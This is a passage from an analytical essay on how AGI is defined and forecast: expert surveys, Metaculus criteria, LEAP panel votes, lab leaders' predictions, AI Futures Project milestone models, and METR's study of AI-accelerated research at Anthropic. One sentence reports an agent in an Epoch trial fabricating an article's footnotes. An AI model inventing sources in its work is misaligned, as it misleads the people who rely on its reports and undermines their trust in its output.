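They solve this by comparing AI with humans at a fixed date. They place AGI at roughly the median performance of individual people today. For superintelligence, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build the AI first. An AI would have to outperform such a group reliably, and perhaps do the work ten times faster.

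The choice of date could easily decide a comparison at the online shop. If an engineer working alone repairs 75% of a hard class of faults, an agent repairs 80%, and the two together repair 95%, the agent outperforms the engineer of a few years ago but is well behind an engineer who uses the agent. Genewein and colleagues consider a definition of superintelligence based on this gap: an AI would qualify once a large group of people could add almost nothing to its performance. They prefer their fixed date, partly because the alternative might set a far higher bar.

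Comparing AI with engineers from a fixed date is useful for measuring how much AI has improved, because the standard doesn't change. An employer deciding whether to keep its engineers needs to compare AI with engineers using the best tools available, since its own engineers will use them. A fixed standard also becomes harder to test over time. Programmers who have worked with AI for years may be slower without it than their predecessors were, so testing them without their tools wouldn't show how well engineers performed in either 2010 or 2026.

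### The case that AI has already crossed the line

Early in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current language models are already AGI. As Johnson explains in the university's account, they think many critics confuse general intelligence with perfection or superintelligence. No individual can do every cognitive task, and even experts make mistakes in their own fields. Chen's conclusion is that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

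Chen and colleagues look for the same kinds of evidence that people use to judge one another, and sort it into three increasingly demanding tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. They judged that leading models had met the first two. In one study, people chatting by text judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human.

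By late 2026, AI had also begun to produce results near the top tier, at least in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

Chen and colleagues also reject several common objections by applying them to people. Language models invent facts, but people also have false memories. The models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence. They argue that speed and profitability may result from general intelligence but are not part of it.

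Agüera y Arcas reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. He told Musser that a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict text, so an AI that masters language gains a much wider range of abilities. Language and other abilities are less closely tied in people, since some who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

The argument in *Nature* works well against a critic who concludes from a single silly failure that AI isn't generally intelligent, but less well against a threshold for work. The specialist standard doesn't require any one person to do everything. A critic can also require an AI to hold one ordinary job, as individual people do all the time, and none of the models in Epoch's November test met that standard. An AI could be as generally intelligent as a person and still do a job badly, as some intelligent people do.

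A comparison of human and AI errors should also measure how often the errors happen, how serious they are and whether the worker notices them, since these are what matter for work. People misremember things, but a researcher who made up an article's footnotes, as one agent did in Epoch's February trial, would probably lose their job.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising benchmark scores don't show that language models meet the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the benchmarks don't test all of them. Chen and colleagues would probably reply that some items on any such list are just features of human brains. The disagreement would then be about which requirements are essential, and higher benchmark scores wouldn't settle that.

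### What each side would accept as evidence

Majumdar's objection is the easiest to answer, since it applies only to claims that don't specify the tasks, the scoring or the resources. Goldfeder and colleagues would want evidence of how quickly an AI learned useful tasks that were new to it. Chen and colleagues already consider the evidence sufficient. To change their minds, a critic would need to find a failure that would also count against a person's general intelligence. Forgetting Monday's instructions by Thursday probably wouldn't qualify, because people with severe amnesia can still reason and converse well.

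Narayanan has said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his view significantly, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. The agents of late 2026 are general enough, but GPT-6 Astra's results on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that someone would still need to check such an assistant's work.

According to Asterisk, the joint essay by Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI 2027 team doesn't treat benchmark scores as decisive. Both camps thought AI might beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance that this wouldn't show that AI could replace software engineers, while the AI 2027 team regarded some tests of research engineering as important evidence. An embarrassing failure wouldn't settle the matter either, since neither camp would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably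 book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

They would learn much more from the automation of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, so full automation with little speedup would be evidence against it. The two groups are working together on measures that could distinguish their predictions earlier.

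## Asking experts and crowds for a date

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI. Machines would pass by doing the jobs that people do for pay, and researchers could measure progress by the share of jobs that machines could do acceptably. In a lecture, Nilsson gave sample jobs including computer programmer, financial examiner, receptionist, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. Programmers and financial examiners do nearly all their work at a computer, but cleaners and roofers don't, so an AI that matched people at every computer task would still fail part of the test.

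*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that also defined its threshold by jobs. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median years respondents gave were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

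Müller and Bostrom avoided "AGI" and "human-level" because those terms would link the survey to particular groups and opinions. One expert still replied that they couldn't say what the "typical human" in the definition was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained whether "most" professions meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in. An AI confined to a computer might be able to do most of the professions on a list, since many are specialised office jobs, but not the work that most people do.

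The 2040 date also depends on who replied. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 in the conference group and 2050 among the most cited. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that people who work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it early. The medians also exclude everyone who answered "never". When asked for the year of a 90% chance, 16.5% gave that answer, and counting them would make the median later than 2075.

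### Every task and every occupation

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several co-authors have surveyed much larger groups since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports their first survey, which 352 researchers answered, 21% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, for which they offered participants $50. It received answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those reached.

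Each of two questions about human-level performance went to a random subset of respondents. One redefined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asked about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents to both were told to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

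Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's answers, giving that person's probability that the milestone would be feasible by year $t$, and then averaged the curves of all $N$ respondents:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

The published date for an even chance is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches one half.

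| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. In 2023, the forecast date for every occupation was still 69 years later than the date for every task.

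In principle, the date for automating every occupation shouldn't be later than the date for automating every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to take over every occupation. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work suggest that a job can include work that nobody lists as a task, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of seven decades.

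Grace and colleagues offer several explanations without settling on one. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the version about occupations had first estimated dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last, which may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may have considered physical work only if their version used the word "occupation". Some may also have given the year when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction.

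There is some indirect evidence that people misread the question as being about adoption. In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the question explicitly rules out the deployment requirement. They also attribute Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" wording to the survey by Grace and colleagues. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers then checked it. If these mistakes survived several rounds of checking, a respondent hurrying through a long survey could easily have made a similar one.

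Averaging the curves can then make the gap much wider. Suppose a share $q$ of respondents think the milestone will never happen, and the others have an average curve $G(t)$. Then $F(t) = (1-q)\,G(t)$, which reaches one half only when

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{2(1-q)}$$

If 20% of respondents say the milestone will never be reached, the published date is the year by which the others give it a 62.5% chance, on average, of having happened. If 40% say never, the others' average has to reach 83%. That may take decades longer, because even people who expect the milestone fairly soon often see a good chance that it will come very late. A change of wording that led a fifth of respondents to switch to "never" could therefore make the date much later, even if everyone else's forecasts stayed the same.

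AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* shows that taking medians instead of averages greatly changes the results, though it expresses very little confidence that medians are better. It also proposes combining the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, which would reach a 50% chance somewhere between 2047 and 2116. That range is less precise than the usual headline of 2047 but probably a fairer summary of what the researchers believed.

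The form of the question affected the forecasts even when the threshold was the same. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and on average they expected a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by a given year, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

Forecast dates are also earlier when AI doesn't have to do every task. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the share of paid human tasks that AI could automate. The median respondent expected an even chance of 90% in 25 years and of 99% in 50 years, so the extra nine percentage points added 25 years to the forecast. Someone who says "nearly all tasks" without giving a percentage could mean either threshold.

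Researchers also did not expect software work to be automated first. When Grace and colleagues asked them which occupation would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, ahead of science, healthcare and management. The respondents were computer scientists naming work close to their own, so they knew its difficulties well but may also have overrated them.

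### Coding milestones that came early

The 2023 survey also covered 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build an AI to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to. Respondents thought there was at least an even chance that by 2028 an AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and at least an even chance that it could download and fine-tune a language model (train it further for some purpose) without help. They also expected that within ten years AI could find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project.

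AI passed these milestones earlier than forecast. The Bun translation and the Linux kernel patches of 2026 were both harder than any coding task on the survey's list. Building a payment site is also much easier than keeping one running, which is when the online shop's double charges occur. The survey's date for running a machine-learning study and writing a paper good enough for a leading conference was about 2042, which was then 19 years away.

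The largest miss was in mathematics. Respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that a survey of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024 gave a later median, about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Both forecasts were too late by about a quarter of a century.

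This is a good reason to suspect that 2047 is also too late, but not that it is 25 years too late, because AI has improved fastest at checkable work such as proofs, and "every task" includes a lot of work that isn't checkable.

### Metaculus and the model car

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and earn points for accuracy. It needs questions that an administrator can settle with a yes or no, so its two main questions on AGI replace the general idea with lists of tests. A single system has to pass every test on a list:

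| Question | What the AI has to do | Computer or robot |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | Pass for a person in a typed conversation, at the standard of an old contest called the Loebner Prize | Computer |
| | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun in a sentence refers to | Computer |
| | Beat 75% of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam, working from images of the pages | Computer |
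| | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Computer |
| General AI | Pass for a person through two hours of hostile questioning with text, images and audio | Computer |
| | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions | Robot |
| | Average 90% on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Computer |
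| | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in the programming test APPS at the first attempt | Computer |

Only the APPS item is a coding task, and its interview problems are short and self-contained. An AI could therefore pass everything on both lists without being able to maintain the online shop's payment system. An AI that matched every programmer in the world could also fail because it couldn't put a wheel on a toy car.

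If $T_1, \dots, T_4$ are the dates on which AI passes the four tests for general AI, the question resolves at the latest of them (ignoring the delay before one system can do everything):

$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4)$$

A forecaster who gives robots a 50% chance of building the Ferrari by 2033 can't, without contradiction, give AGI a higher chance of arriving by then, no matter how good AI becomes at software. The exam and coding items look easy for the models of 2026, so the date now depends mostly on the robot and the long conversation. That makes it a poor forecast of when AI will match people at computer tasks.

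Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They argue that criteria concrete enough to settle a forecast are usually easier to meet than AGI itself, and so produce earlier dates than surveys do. The exam items fit this argument well, but the robot requirement makes the forecast date later.

### A panel that votes on whether AGI exists

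The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its members include AI scientists, econom, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They think about their answers longer than most survey respondents do. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

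In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters for a date for AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the most precise definitions of AGI in any survey. A commercially available AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the AI can cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The standard is human performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise as people get better tools.

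This is close to the broad reading of "any software task", with the AI compared to specialists. But a footnote on the same page describes the threshold as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

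These dates apply only if the panel agrees before 2100, so the overall dates are later. For an expert who held all the median views, the overall chance by 2050 would be $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$. The overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached $0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5\%$. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which gives a date of about 2057.

That is ten years later than Grace and colleagues' date of 2047, although their threshold is harder in most respects. It covers physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The difference in wording alone would have made the panel's date earlier. The two groups and the methods of combining their answers also differ, and the panel has to forecast its own future opinion, which may lag behind the technology. Its members will probably vote before anyone has tested an AI against a 90th-percentile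 professional in every office job.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The panel expects AI to match professionals in every office occupation about 20 years later, so it evidently regards that as a very different milestone from completing a day's well-specified coding.

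The experts' short-term forecasts soon looked cautious. Their median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed.

An earlier question in the series came closer to the narrow reading. It described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI achieves several feats, including outcompeting any human software engineer, writing prize-worthy novels and finding new cancer cures. *Introducing LEAP* originally gave the average expert's chance of this as 23%. A reader objected that this misreported what the panel had answered, and the institute corrected it. Because the scenario covered all of these feats together, even a clear answer wouldn't have shown when experts expected AI to outcompete software engineers.

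### Dates from the laboratories

The people who run AI laboratories give earlier dates than most of the experts in these surveys. Demis Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", as Todd reports. Hassabis usually uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, his colleague at Google DeepMind, has for years given an even chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do.

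*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists 2026 to 2027 as the date given by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and 2029 as Musk's. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do whatever a person working remotely can do. His threshold is much higher than Legg's, yet his date is earlier. Their definitions can't explain that, so he and Legg must disagree about how fast AI is improving or differ in how firmly they mean their dates.

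OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is loosely defined and covers only one profession. Altman predicts that OpenAI will have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. That deadline is soon, but whether it is met depends on his own judgment.

"Could", "even chance" and "target" are different kinds of statement, but tables of leaders' dates usually omit the distinction. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, Hassabis won't have been wrong, because he said only that it could arrive by then. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, that would count somewhat against Legg's estimate, but events given a 50% chance should fail to happen half the time.

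### How accurate the forecasts have been

Experts' forecasts have been both too early and too late. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. The most common answer was more than 50 years, which still seems right, but many chose 20 years, which was too early. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 respondents gave AI an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040, but in 2025 people were already mistaking GPT-4.5 for a human more often than not.

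Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd, a member of LEAP, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. His own forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, was 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average. AI reached 53% a year early. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

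AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the leaders a much worse record. By September it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as misses, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, though, and grades an event that comes six months late the same as one that never comes. Todd's method is more useful for estimating how much time to add to a leader's date. Neither record is much help in judging forecasts of AGI itself, since a forecaster can be good at predicting next year's test scores and bad at predicting when AI will do every office job.

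Superforecasters' poor results are a particular problem for the panel. Their reputation comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years and resemble past events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that superforecasters and experts had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. Respondents to a survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did better, and their median forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. But they were largely junior AI professionals with views typical of the AI safety community, and people who expect AGI soon may be more willing to take such a survey.

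Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by describing their survey only vaguely in the invitation, and found no sign that the bias affected the results much. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia did, however, expect HLMI 11 years earlier than the others.

Incentives affect the laboratories more. Their leaders raise money and recruit staff on the promise of powerful AI, which gives them a reason to name early dates. They also see models months before anyone else, so their dates may contain useful information. Todd's results suggest that outsiders who dismissed those dates as marketing made the larger mistake over this period, though a slowdown in progress would quickly reverse that.

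Surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues treat this shared shift as a stronger signal than any single forecast. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters all saw the same AI models come out. A long run of revisions in one direction also suggests that forecasters have reacted too slowly, since a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now.

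An older suspicion, that experts place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead whenever anyone asks, has less support. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a "moving horizon" but note that the finding rests on limited data. It also doesn't fit the surveys by Grace and colleagues, in which the estimated wait for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

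Nearly all of these dates also assume that development continues. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. If governments slowed or stopped that work, a forecast that assumed no major disruption could be far too early even if its assumptions about the technology were right.

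These forecasts are hard to correct because they share no rule for deciding when AGI has arrived. Metaculus uses a list of tests, LEAP uses a vote, and a tournament that closed in 2022 relied on the judgment of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Benaich grades his predictions each year and requires every condition to be met, which gave him two hits, five partial hits and three misses last time. He can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027" because it has no conditions.

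Sarma and colleagues find that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts for checking anyone's calibration, few benchmarks that last, and little independent testing of the most influential models. They don't think better definitions would end the disagreement, because people with the same training and the same data still reach very different conclusions. They advise against planning around a single date and recommend agreeing in advance on events that would change the plan. One example they give is an AI completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks, which an employer could check without deciding whether to call the AI AGI.

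## Forecasting from trends: the AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts specific milestones instead of a date for AGI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses "AGI" only as a loose name for the whole set.

### What the three milestones require

An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the leading human experts at almost every kind of mental work.

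The definitions of AC and SAR use a company's choice between people and AI instead of a list of tasks. The company would have to weigh speed, cost, reliability and breadth together. It might choose an AI that wrote worse code than its engineers but worked a hundred times faster. It might also reject an AI that was better at nine out of ten kinds of coding if the company couldn't release its software without the tenth. The engineers know the company's systems well, so the AI can't pass just by beating newcomers.

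No company is likely to have to choose between engineers and AI, because it can use both. The 2025 model therefore uses a more concrete test. An AC, working alone on today's projects with 5% of the company's computing power, would get as much coding done as the company's human coders would without AI. Engineers could still be worth keeping once an AI passes this test, for example to check its work.

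AC fits the narrow reading of "software task", but it covers only the coding that AI companies do, so an online shop with an old payment system might still need its engineers. TED-AI fits the broad reading. In the 2025 model, an AI qualifies as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. This standard is lower than the definition suggests, since an AI could do most remote jobs as well as the people who hold them without being better than the top experts.

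SAR covers only one profession, but that profession includes choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste. METR and Epoch AI both found AI weak at this kind of judgment in late 2026.

### Extending the time horizon

The 2025 model estimated when AC would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. This requires a judgment about how long an AC's horizon would be. Naam's comparison with company data suggests that horizons on real work are much shorter than the ones METR measures.

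Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, at first required a horizon of three years at an 80% success rate. By April 2026 he had reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland had estimated about 130 years. If the horizon doubles every four months, lowering the requirement from three years to one brings forward the date it is met by about six months, and raising it from one year to 130 delays that date by 28 months.

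In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a reason why a fairly short horizon might be enough. People can hardly ever divide an hour of debugging between them, but they routinely divide a year-long project. If AI could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some copies could plan a large project while others did the parts. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

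The forecast also depends on whether the doublings get faster. Suppose the next doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after

$$\frac{d}{1-r}$$

months. With $d = 4$, that is 40 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last and 80 months if each is 5% shorter. If they all take equally long, it never happens. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026 by Thomas Kwa, found that changing this one assumption could move the AI Futures Project's date for AC from 2028 to 2049.

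The AI Futures Project expects faster doublings because it thinks some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length. It treats the horizon as the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person, so such an AI would have an infinite horizon. But METR's horizon doesn't account for how often people fail, so an AI could outperform people at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon. The argument for faster doublings is therefore weaker for METR's data than for the project's own version of the horizon.

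### Extending coding uplift

By August 2026 the forecasters preferred to extend coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. They use the excess because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. If uplift is $U_0$ now, an AC requires $U^*$, and the excess doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

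$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, 20 needed and a doubling every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

| Uplift now | Months per doubling | Uplift needed | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | May 2028 |
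| 1.04 | 5 | 20 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | June 2029 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | December 2027 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | September 2028 |

The forecast depends least on the required uplift. Doubling the excess that an AC needs adds only five months, but if the excess takes twice as long to double, the whole wait is twice as long. This is an advantage over forecasting from the time horizon, because the forecasters' requirements for the horizon differed by a factor of 130.

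An AI able to replace the engineers could speed them up 20-fold rather than twofold, because by the time AI can handle the hardest coding, it will probably do the rest almost instantly. People would then spend all their time on the small part where it is slow. Uplift is 2 if AI does half the work in no time, and 20 if it does 95%.

The evidence about current uplift was poor. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because a METR study had found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought those figures were too low, since developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a much higher average of 4 in an April survey. METR (2026) had already criticised the use of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge their own speedup.

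Kwa (2026) tried to estimate uplift from output instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, under every economic model he tried. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him. If agents write three lines where an engineer would have written one, most of the eightfold increase comes from longer code rather than more work.

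The doubling time comes largely from the same staff surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to researchers who think growth is slower.

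They argue that exaggeration by staff shouldn't affect the trend unless it is getting worse, but this is true only if staff exaggerate the excess by a constant factor. If everyone adds 0.2 to the true figure, the true excess rose from 0.05 to 2.8, doubling every 1.2 months. Because the trend starts so close to zero, it is very sensitive to small errors in the first survey.

### Extending revenue

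The forecasters also extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue. They assume that revenue rises exponentially with the company's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and guess what that revenue will be when the company first has an AC.

Revenue is easy to measure, but its growth rate keeps changing. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If the revenue needed is ten times the guess, the forecast date is about 13 months too early at the 2026 growth rate and two years too early at the 2024 rate. A company can also earn more by using more of its chips to serve customers, without its AI getting better at coding.

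Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement would mean more if the methods had been independent, but Kokotajlo chose the inputs for each by judgment, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing beliefs.

### How the dates moved before November 2026

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a future in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. The medians for coding have since moved in both directions:

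| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | 2030 | – | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The 2025 dates from April are for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than AC.

In December 2025, the forecasters moved their dates later, mainly because they had corrected their model rather than because AI had progressed more slowly than they expected. With Lifland's inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had ignored that improvements get harder to find, and it contained a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff, accounting for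 the computing power that experiments need, and changes to other inputs each added about a year.

Four months later, new data reversed much of this change. METR's revised test suite showed faster growth, and models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

In August, each forecaster also gave a range for AC:

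| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters had the same model and evidence, but they disagreed greatly about how late AC might arrive. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 44 years, allowing for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a shortage of useful training data. All these dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible.

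### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published a study of whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on it for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

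METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public measurement of this speedup uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

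Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration at Anthropic wasn't real.

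The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from the public models alone. Including the internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

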